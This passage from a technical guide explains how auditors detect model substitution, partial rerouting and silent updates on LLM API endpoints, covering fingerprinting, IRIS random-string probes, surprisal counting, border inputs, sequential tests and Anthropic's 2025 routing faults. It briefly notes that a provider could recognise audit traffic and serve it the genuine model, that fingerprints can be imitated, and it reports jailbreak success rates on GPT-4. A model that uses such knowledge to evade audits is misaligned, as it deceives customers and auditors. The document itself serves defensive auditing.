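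where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 110 selected tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a summary with only 70 scores −4 and probably didn't come from the claimed model.

In tests on four small models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks. It was less consistent with quantized copies. It flagged 8-bit copies of three of the models at least 92% of the time, but those of the smallest model only 4% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of task. Heavy rewriting of the summaries also weakened the signal.

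The approach requires the provider to cooperate and the auditor to have trusted access to each model beforehand. It also checks only the summary, so a provider could have the claimed model write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest linking the summary more tightly to the answer or adding attestation.

### What a match is worth

A match shows that an endpoint behaves like the enrolled model on the probes, but the weights may still differ. Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with five versions that other people had trained further. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its refusals, because it still answered most of the probes the same way. A medical version was the furthest away, partly because it claimed that OpenAI had made it. People relying on published safety results most need to detect the version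 without refusals, so they need separate tests of refusals even when the fingerprint matches.

A mismatch also needs care because, as in the coin-flip example, many flagged endpoints may be honest. Suppose a fingerprint test gives the right verdict for 95% of honest endpoints and 95% of dishonest ones, and 5% of endpoints are dishonest. The probability that a flagged endpoint is dishonest is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.05}=\frac{1}{2}$$

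Among 1,000 endpoints, the test would flag about 48 of the 50 dishonest ones and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so half of its flags would be false. A pass would be more informative, since only about 0.3% of the endpoints that passed would be dishonest.

If a second test were equally accurate and erred for unrelated reasons, the probability that a flagged endpoint serves a different model would rise from 50% after one flag to 95% after two. Sending the same probes again may not help, because a system prompt that caused the first false alarm would probably cause another. A different kind of test is better, such as asking about obscure facts after finding a mismatch in random numbers.

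Researchers have also shown that a weaker model can imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A match is therefore reasonable evidence against an accidental mix-up or a careless substitution, but weak evidence against deliberate deception. Imitation doesn't weaken a mismatch as evidence in the same way, because a dishonest provider has no reason to fake one.

If the fingerprint points to a different model, the auditor can test that identification. Suppose an endpoint sold as Heron looks like Egret. The auditor can collect fresh answers from a trusted Egret endpoint and use the MMD test to compare the Heron endpoint's answers with those of both models, keeping the system prompt and settings the same wherever possible. If the endpoint's answers differ clearly from Heron's but not from Egret's, the evidence for substitution is much stronger than the fingerprint alone. If they differ from both, the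 endpoint may be running a relative of either model or a model that is not in the library.

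## Detect substitution on only some requests

A provider can save money by sending, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model and the rest to the model the customer asked for. This partial substitution can also happen without intent to deceive, for instance when a gateway sends requests to a backup model at busy times.

Let P be the distribution of the claimed model's answers, R that of the substitute's, and ε the share of requests that the substitute answers. If those requests are a random selection, the endpoint's answers follow the mixture

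$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R$$

An honest endpoint has ε = 0, and one that always substitutes has ε = 1.

A small ε barely changes the average score because most answers still come from the claimed model. Suppose Heron solves 80% of exam questions and the cheaper Egret solves 60%. If an endpoint sold as Heron always used Egret, an auditor would need about 80 questions on each side of the comparison to detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the endpoint used Egret for only a tenth of its answers, its expected score would be 78%, and the auditor would need about 6,500 questions on each side for the same power. The number of questions needed grows roughly as 1/ε².

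Two-sample tests have the same weakness, as Cai and colleagues found for the MMD test. The average powers that Zhu and colleagues reported for the rank test don't show how well it detects substitution on 10% of requests.

How easily a test detects a mixture also depends on the two models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on questions that the claimed model usually gets right and cheaper models miss. When OpenAI's cheaper Luna replaced GPT-6 Astra on 10% of requests, the test never flagged the mixture, and at 25% it flagged only 4% of mixtures. When Claude Haiku replaced Claude Opus 5 on 25% of requests, the test flagged every mixture. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 trials of each claimed model without substitution.

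### How many requests an audit needs

An alternative to comparing averages is to look for single answers that the claimed model would rarely give. Call such an answer a tell, and let q be the probability that a substituted answer is one. Suppose for now that the claimed model never produces a tell. Each request then has a probability of εq of returning one, and the probability that m independent requests return none is

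$$(1-\varepsilon q)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon q m}$$

To keep the probability of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs

$$m\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* measured q = 0.42 when a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model replaced the 16-bit original. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.00/0.042, or about 72 requests. It gives 143 at ε = 0.05 and 714 at ε = 0.01. Halving ε doubles the number of requests needed, whereas it would roughly quadruple the number needed for a comparison of averages.

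By the same formula, if 500 requests return no tells, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is below 3/(500 × 0.42), or 1.4%. But that limit holds only for this substitute. For one with q = 0.05, it would be 12%.

Real audits need more than 72 requests because honest endpoints also return tells. In the Qwen experiment, about 5% of the original model's answers counted as tells. At that rate, an honest endpoint has a 97.5% chance of returning at least one tell in 72 requests, so an auditor who flagged every endpoint that returned a tell would flag nearly all the honest ones.

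The auditor has to count the tells instead. With ε = 0.1, the expected share of tells is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 42% = 8.7%, compared with 5% for an honest endpoint. Distinguishing the two takes about 500 requests for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% chance of missing the substitution. The auditor flags an endpoint that returns 34 or more tells.

Defining a tell more strictly can make tells rarer among honest answers, but it usually lowers q too. Showing that honest tells are rare enough also takes a lot of reference data. For a single tell to justify a flag in an audit of m requests, the rate of tells among honest answers must be at most about 0.05/m. Finding no tells in N reference answers shows only that this rate is probably below 3/N, so m can be at most N/60. A thousand reference answers would support an audit of just 16 requests, and 10,000 would support 166.

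### Asking for random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proposes IRIS, a method that measures these rates in advance and uses them to decide how many requests to send. IRIS uses only the returned text, so it also works for closed models if the auditor has a trusted reference endpoint.

The auditor begins by asking the reference model and some likely substitutes for random strings, such as 16 zeros and ones or eight digits. Models have habits in such strings, just as they do when they pick single random numbers. The software describes each string with 179 numbers, including how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability that each model in the library wrote a given string. The score of string y is

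$$s(y)=-\ln \hat P(\text{reference}\mid y)$$

The score is 0.7 if the classifier gives the reference model a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 1%. A string counts as a tell if its score is above a threshold.

Next comes a pilot, using strings that the classifier did not see in training. For each kind of probe and each candidate substitute, the software tries several thresholds and measures how often the reference and the substitute produce tells. From these two rates it calculates how many requests would detect a chosen ε with the desired power. (To look for full substitution, IRIS averages the scores instead. The pilot measures how quickly errors fall as it averages up to four answers, and the software extrapolates from there.)

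The auditor fixes the probe, the threshold and the number of requests before contacting the suspect endpoint. Otherwise, the auditor could keep sending requests until an honest endpoint looked suspicious by chance. Some tests are designed to let the auditor check the result after every answer. In simulations with ε = 0.3, one such test flagged two different substitutes after 28 and 68 answers on average, while flagging 0.45% of honest endpoints.

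After the audit, the share of tells also gives an estimate of ε. If f is that share and α is the honest rate, then

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

Suppose α is 5%, q is 42%, and 48 of 500 answers are tells, so f is 9.6%. The estimate of ε is then (9.6 − 5)/(42 − 5), or about 12%, with a 95% interval from chance alone of about 5% to 19%. If the substitute is not in the library, q is unknown but at most 100%, so ε is probably at least (9.6 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 5%.

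To test the method, the researchers mixed real answers from 17 models available through OpenRouter. With 80 requests and ε = 0.3, the average power was 85% and the average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of claimed and substitute models, those in which the substitute's rate of tells was at least 15 points above the claimed model's. The other 54 pairs included close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3, and claimed models whose random strings were not distinctive, such as GPT-4.1. The method reached 95% power for only about half of all 272 pairs.

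Power was much lower for smaller shares, at 30% for ε = 0.1 and 11% for ε = 0.05. The paper also estimates that about 32 requests are enough at ε = 0.1, but it bases this on how well the scores rank mixed batches above honest ones, without fixing a false-alarm rate. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for choosing how many requests to send in an audit.

The false-alarm rate also varied between pairs. It was above 5% for 7.8% of them and 56% for one. A more cautious version of the test lowered the average rate to 0.65% and the highest to 39%, but it also reduced the power from 85% to 78%.

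The calculated number of requests also didn't reliably achieve the intended power. In a separate check aimed at 90% power, the average was 73%, and only 17.8% of the usable pairs reached the target. The software estimated the rates from only about 33 answers per pair. An auditor should collect several hundred reference answers and treat the calculated number of requests as a minimum.

### Are differences between providers faults?

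The same researchers also compared real providers of three open-weight models. They collected 80 answers to each of two probes from every provider. The software could distinguish the providers in 14 of the 15 pairs that served the same model. The exception was two companies that both served Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits.

This result does not show that 14 providers, or even one, substituted a model. The researchers compared the providers with one another and not with a trusted copy of the weights, so they can't tell which provider in a flagged pair was unusual. One unusual provider can also cause several flags. DekaLLM, for example, was in three of the six flagged pairs for Mistral Nemo. Chance may also explain one or two flags, because the researchers reported the more revealing of two probes for each pair. If each probe had a 5% false-alarm rate, up to about 10% of pairs serving identical models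 would have been flagged.

The providers disclosed some of the differences. DeepInfra advertised a 4-bit copy of a DeepSeek model and Novita advertised an 8-bit one, which is not a fault if the customer saw the listing. Other differences are harder to explain. DeepInfra and DekaLLM both advertised Mistral Nemo at 8 bits, but the software could tell their answers apart perfectly. The paper attributes this to low-level software, without testing whether a hidden system prompt or a bug could have caused it.

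Artificial Analysis (2026) lists quantization, custom kernels, tuned serving software and bugs as reasons endpoints for the same model differ in accuracy. Only the bugs are clearly faults, and none of these causes involves serving a different model. An auditor who finds such a difference should therefore compare both endpoints with a local copy of the weights and check whether the difference affects results that users care about.

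Differences in settings can also trigger a flag when IRIS compares an endpoint with a trusted reference. Small changes in temperature led to flags in only 8% of audits, but a change between minimal and high reasoning effort led to flags in 61%. At minimal effort, for example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its eight-digit strings with 274, compared with 8% at high effort. The auditor should therefore match the reasoning effort before sending any probes.

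### Counting surprising answers

*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for signs of substitution in answers to ordinary prompts. The method needs a local copy of the claimed model, so it works only for open-weight models. To distinguish partial substitution from honest settings, it uses the fact that a higher temperature makes all of an endpoint's answers somewhat more improbable under the claimed model, whereas a substitute adds a few very improbable ones.

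The auditor runs each answer through the local copy and finds the probability of every token at temperature T. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Let sₜ be the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the average surprisal to expect at that position, and σₜ² its variance. The standardized surprisal of the whole answer is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

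A score near 0 is typical of the claimed model at that temperature, and a score above 3 would be rare.

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the local copy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A typical answer contains three of the unlikely tokens, and an answer with nine has a z of 3.65. If the provider used a temperature of 1.6 instead of 1, the probabilities would be about 80% and 20%. A typical answer would then contain six unlikely tokens, and the answer with nine would have a z of only 1.4.

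Because the auditor usually doesn't know the provider's temperature, the software estimates it from the whole batch of answers. It tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\Big|\sum_r z_r(T)\Big|$$

where r runs over the answers. A few substituted answers barely affect this estimate. In one test with 10% substitution, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.57. The software then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 at the fitted temperature.

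Other honest settings, such as penalties for repeated words, can also push some answers above 3. The auditor therefore runs the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulates many audits of each. For each configuration, the software finds the count that only 5% of audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold.

For Qwen3.8-27B with short answers, an audit raised a flag if more than seven of its 200 answers were surprising. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. If 42% of those were surprising, as in the earlier Qwen example, about 60% of audits would raise a flag.

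TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma 4 31B. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. The company chose the endpoints based on the providers' descriptions and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. It did not inspect their weights, so it was partly assuming that they were honest.

The company simulated partial substitution by mixing answers from a local copy of the claimed model with real API answers from other models. The table gives the power with 200 requests when 5%, 10% or 25% of the answers came from the substitute. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature. The long ones had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings.

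| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers: 5%, 10%, 25% | Long answers: 5%, 10%, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 9%, 33%, 73% | 19%, 69%, 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 11%, 42%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23%, 73%, 98% | 74%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 29%, 83%, 100% | 69%, 99%, 100% |
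| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76%, 100%, 100% | 94%, 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 29%, 89%, 100% | 95%, 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56%, 100%, 100% | 96%, 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 54%, 99%, 100% | 96%, 100%, 100% |

The method easily detected models from another developer, and longer answers usually helped. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the claimed Qwen model. When the developer's own platform served it, the method almost never detected it in long answers, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help.

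The developer's default settings are the most likely reason. With long answers, the method had 69% power to detect 10% substitution when another provider served the same older model. With short answers, for which the auditor fixed the temperature, the two sources gave similar results. An auditor should therefore test with both fixed and default settings, and set a lower false-alarm rate for each test to keep the combined rate acceptable.

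The method detects quantization poorly. It flagged the 4-bit Qwen endpoints in fewer than 1% of audits and the 4-bit Gemma endpoints with long answers in 2% to 53%. Some of those Gemma endpoints also ignored the temperature setting or added a system prompt.

The finding that the MMD and rank tests fail at 10% substitution comes from TokenRhythm's own comparison, which used adapted versions of both tests. Its MMD test used two answers per prompt instead of about ten. In a separate check with ten, the test still detected neither of two substitute models when they answered up to 25% of requests. The smaller number of answers therefore probably does not fully explain the failure, but independent researchers should repeat the comparison before auditors rely on it.

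An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one processor. At that price, an auditor can afford to repeat it with new prompts.

### Make test traffic look ordinary

The calculations above hold only if the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that recognised test requests could answer them with the claimed model and use another model for the rest. The auditor would then find no substitution, however many requests they sent. The auditor therefore needs prompts, accounts and timing that resemble ordinary use.

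Requests for random strings are a problem here because few customers send them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* suggests adding the request to a real task, so the answer begins with a short random string and then continues normally. The researchers did not test this, but they did reword the probes for five commercial models. With eight answers, a classifier trained on the new wording still identified every model. Classifiers trained on the original wording were right only 40% to 74% of the time, so the auditor should collect reference answers with the same wording as the test.

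*API-TAIL* instead uses real conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and sends each prompt once, but ordinary text gives less information per answer. The IRIS researchers trained a simple classifier on the Llama answers that Gao and colleagues had collected from nine providers, and it identified the right provider at most 13% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. For open-weight models, a local copy can partly make up for this. For closed models, the auditor may need many more ordinary prompts, or naturally worded questions about obscure facts.

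A provider may know which accounts belong to a testing organisation and treat them differently. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes sending identical requests from the company's main account and from separate accounts opened as any developer would, then investigating if the results differ materially. The company's terms also forbid providers from identifying its traffic and serving it differently, and it can remove those that do from its rankings. Most auditors can't penalise providers this way, so separate accounts are more important for them.

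Comparing accounts can reveal unequal treatment even without a reference copy of the model. Suppose a telltale sign of substitution appears in one of 200 answers to an account the provider knows is an auditor's, and in 12 of 200 answers to an ordinary account. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the sign appears equally often in both accounts, the provider may still be substituting another model on both.

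Spreading requests over different hours and days also helps, because a provider may use a backup model only at busy times, and a gateway may keep sending one customer's requests to the same model for a while. The IRIS paper simulated the gateway case with 80 requests and ε = 0.3. When the gateway chose a model separately for each request, the power was 100%. When it kept the same model for about 16 requests at a time, the power fell to 77%, because the audit then contained only about five independent choices. The estimate of ε was still right on average, but its 95% interval contained the true value only 35% of the time.

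One round of testing may not be enough either. Wu and colleagues retested 35 reseller-model combinations after 11 to 18 days, and seven of them gained or lost a flag.

Fresh questions prevent a provider from recognising a published test set, and they make the endpoint less likely to return a stored answer. Artificial Analysis draws new prompts from a large collection for each run and sends the same ones to every endpoint. An auditor can do the same, keep the questions private until the audit ends, and then publish them so others can check the results.

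The questions should also cover the kinds of requests that users care about. If a provider substitutes another model only for long documents, an audit with short prompts won't detect it. Someone checking a service that summarises contracts should send it contracts, and calculate ε separately for long and short ones if there are enough answers.

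## Watch an endpoint for silent updates

A test result applies only to the period when the auditor was sending requests. To detect later changes, the auditor sends the same prompts again and compares the new answers with the endpoint's earlier ones. This comparison can show only whether the endpoint changed, not whether it serves the right model, because the answers will also match if it served the same wrong model both times.

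### GPT-4 from March to June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots, so the change between them was not strictly a silent update, but the comparison showed how much a model can change in three months under one product name.

One task consisted of 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?" GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

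All 500 numbers were prime, however. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". In most cases neither had actually tried the divisions. If a model answers "prime" with probability a whatever the number, its expected accuracy on a set that is half primes and half composites is

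$$\tfrac{1}{2}a+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Both versions would have scored about 50% on such a set, with no 95-point drop. The essay concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed and that the study contained no evidence of lost ability. That is right, but accuracy on a balanced set would have hidden a real change, which the all-prime set detected very well despite being a poor measure of mathematical ability.

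The programming results have a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy exercises to the website LeetCode, exactly as the model returned them. The site accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. In a longer version of their paper, they removed the extra text, and 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The programs had improved, but a company that passed the June output straight to other software would still have seen most of it fail.

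GPT-4 also refused more often in June than in March. The share of 100 sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and with a popular jailbreak the share fell from 78% to 31%. In this case, anyone relying on the March refusal rate would have thought the June model less safe than it was.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a single version's answers vary between runs. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, while 3% to 7% changed when the same version was run twice. An auditor needs to know this run-to-run variation before interpreting a difference between dates.

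### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Repeating whole benchmarks is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The paper's own method is the comparison of average log probabilities described earlier, applied to one endpoint at two different times. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in each of two periods, and n is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

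$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −2.10 to −1.92. The absolute changes are 0.12 and 0.18, so S is 0.15. A permutation test shows whether the usual variation could explain a value that large.

The researchers tried this on five small open-weight models and 290 altered copies, some only slightly changed. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

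| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs use GPT-4.1's prices and assume one request per prompt each hour. Each test compared two samples of ten answers per prompt, so at that rate an auditor needs ten hours to collect the new sample. Sending all ten requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

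The method could detect a single step of further training on one conversation. It could also detect a copy with one weight in 1,024 set to zero, whereas the MMD test needed half of them to be zero. Training a small set of extra weights was much harder to detect. In one small Qwen model, one such step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on endpoints serving open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Of the four providers the researchers asked, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities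 stayed the same.

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers can also block such cheap requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The method can also miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that ends answers sooner.

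### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get nearly the same sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the weights determines which of those tokens the model outputs.

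With only two candidates, the formula for temperature from the beginning gives the leading token a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

where g is its lead in score and T is the temperature. Suppose an update to Heron, the invented model, raises one token's score by 0.01.

| Temperature | Ordinary prompt, lead grows from 2 to 2.01 | Border input, lead grows from 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.08% to 88.18% | 50% to 50.25% |
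| 0.01 | Practically 100% both times | 50% to 73% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% both times | 50% to 99.995% |

To detect the change on the border input at temperature 1, an auditor would need more than 600,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it, but a handful is enough at temperature 0.001. If nothing has changed, three answers to an evenly split prompt are all the same 25% of the time. The probability of this happening on five such prompts at once is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

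Border inputs are easy to find, even though exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Computers round scores, which makes some of them equal, and the varying batch sizes described earlier can change which token scores highest in a near-tie, even at temperature 0. The software sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. With 2,000 prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints.

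The software then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check takes three new answers per input and computes the total variation distance

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

between the old shares p and the new shares q. If the old answers were evenly split between two tokens and the new ones are all the same token, the distance is 0.5. The software averages it over the five inputs.

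This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine small models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of the MMD test at temperature 0 reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect on 29 January that sent requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

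The method depends on the temperature setting, so it will lose most of its power on the growing number of endpoints that ignore or reject it. Border inputs are also specific to a model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that the auditor may have to find new ones each time the model changes, and instead uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints.

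### Three faults at Anthropic

Both methods work best when a change affects every request. The faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) affected only some requests and lasted for weeks. Unlike the Claude Code changes of 2026, they also reached API customers.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

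The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU processors. From 25 August, models sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third arose from an attempt to fix an older bug. Some parts of the software used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could differ on which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

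If a share p of requests is misrouted and every misrouted answer is recognisable, the number of independent requests that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Sonnet 4 requests | Share misrouted | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic's service, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
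| Google's Vertex AI | Below 0.0004% | At least 749,000 |

These are minimums, since most misrouted answers probably looked ordinary. If only one in ten was recognisable, a tester would need about 3,700 requests instead of 373, and 186 instead of 18. The smaller batch would also have to be sent during the right hour. In early August, a daily check of 15 requests, as in the border-input study, would have had only an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server.

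Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. An auditor who sent 373 requests in ten long conversations could therefore have had little more than ten independent chances of reaching a wrong server, and about an 8% chance of detecting the problem instead of 95%.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often still gets the right answer after an isolated mistake. The company also thought it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

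Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and committed to running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. An outsider who had detected the misrouting in August could not have told from the answers whether it was an accident.

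### False alarms from repeated tests

Monitoring means running the same test again and again, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests Heron's endpoint once a day at the 5% level and nothing ever changes. The probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 78.5\%$$

and over a year the auditor should expect about 18. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* covered the equivalent of 42.8 years of hourly tests, or about 375,000 tests, so a 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers instead required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

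The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. An overall rate of 5% becomes 0.17% per test for 30 daily tests and 0.014% for a year of daily tests. At 0.014%, a permutation test needs at least 7,300 random splits, because its smallest meaningful p-value is about one divided by the number of splits. To keep a power of 80%, the auditor also needs about 2.8 times as many answers per day as a test at 5% would need.

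A cheaper way to reduce false alarms is to repeat each failed test with new answers. If the auditor raises an alarm only when both tests fail, chance produces about one false alarm in 400 days. This figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but the tests share a baseline. If that baseline was unusual by chance, it will bias all later tests in the same direction, so the baseline should be much larger than a day's sample.

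Some newer methods let the auditor check after every answer without fixing the number of tests in advance. They work like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the endpoint has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. After t answers the stake is

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

where p is the old probability of each answer and q is the probability the auditor bets on. If nothing has changed, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

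Say Heron has been answering a border input with "A" half the time, and the auditor bets that the rate is now 90%. Each "A" multiplies the stake by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If an update makes Heron always answer "A", the stake passes 20 after six answers.

In this simple version, the stake shrinks while the model stays the same, so a change after several months without one would take a long time to detect. To avoid this, the auditor can divide the starting stake into 365 parts and start a new bet with one part each day. Each part then has to grow 7,300-fold to reach 20 by itself, which takes 16 answers instead of six.

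*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses Ville's inequality in this way, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* uses a related method. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the benefit on evaluation systems whose automated judge might also change. A common rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A betting-style test raised them in only 3% and detected 83% to 100% of the changes. A classical method calibrated beforehand had a false alarm rate of 3% to 8%, but it caught the subtlest change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

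### From the baseline to an alarm

The auditor should record the baseline on the day of the evaluation. If the auditor starts a month later, nobody can tell whether the endpoint changed in between. A pinned snapshot needs a baseline too, because the developer may promise only that the weights won't change. The baseline should include the cheap probes, which detect small changes, and some of the evaluated tasks and harmful requests, which show whether a change matters. The probes should record log probabilities where the endpoint returns them.

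The auditor can reasonably run the cheap probes every hour and the tasks every week, at varying times of day. The auditor also needs to send several hundred requests occasionally, each in a new conversation, to catch faults that affect only a few requests. The requests should come from several accounts and regions and cover each platform being audited, because an update may not reach all of them at once. Anthropic, for example, finished correcting its routing on its own service and on Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. The auditor should keep the results for each account, region and platform separate, and count all of them when correcting for repeated tests.

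When an alarm goes off, the auditor should repeat the test with new answers collected through another account. If the difference persists, the auditor should rule out a change on their own side, such as an updated software library. Sending the same probes to a local copy, or to an endpoint that should not have changed, helps with this. If a model grades the answers, the auditor should also have it regrade some saved ones, since the grader may have changed.

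The auditor can then look for an explanation in the returned version name, the system_fingerprint, the provider's changelog and its status page. A missing notice doesn't mean the alarm was false, because the notice may come late. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that the company had identified the causes of the faults. Asking the provider directly is also worthwhile, though Lambda and Nebius would not explain the alarms on their endpoints.

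To measure the size of the change, the auditor repeats the saved tasks and harmful requests. A company that has built a product on the endpoint may want to set limits for these results in advance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks against the company's standards, which block a failing update until someone has reviewed it. That works when the company can stay on the old version during the review. After a silent update the old version is gone, so the company can only accept the new one, switch off the feature or move to another model.

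Finally, the auditor collects a new baseline, using new border inputs if the old ones no longer produce split answers. The auditor also records the date of the change so that nobody later pools answers from before and after it.

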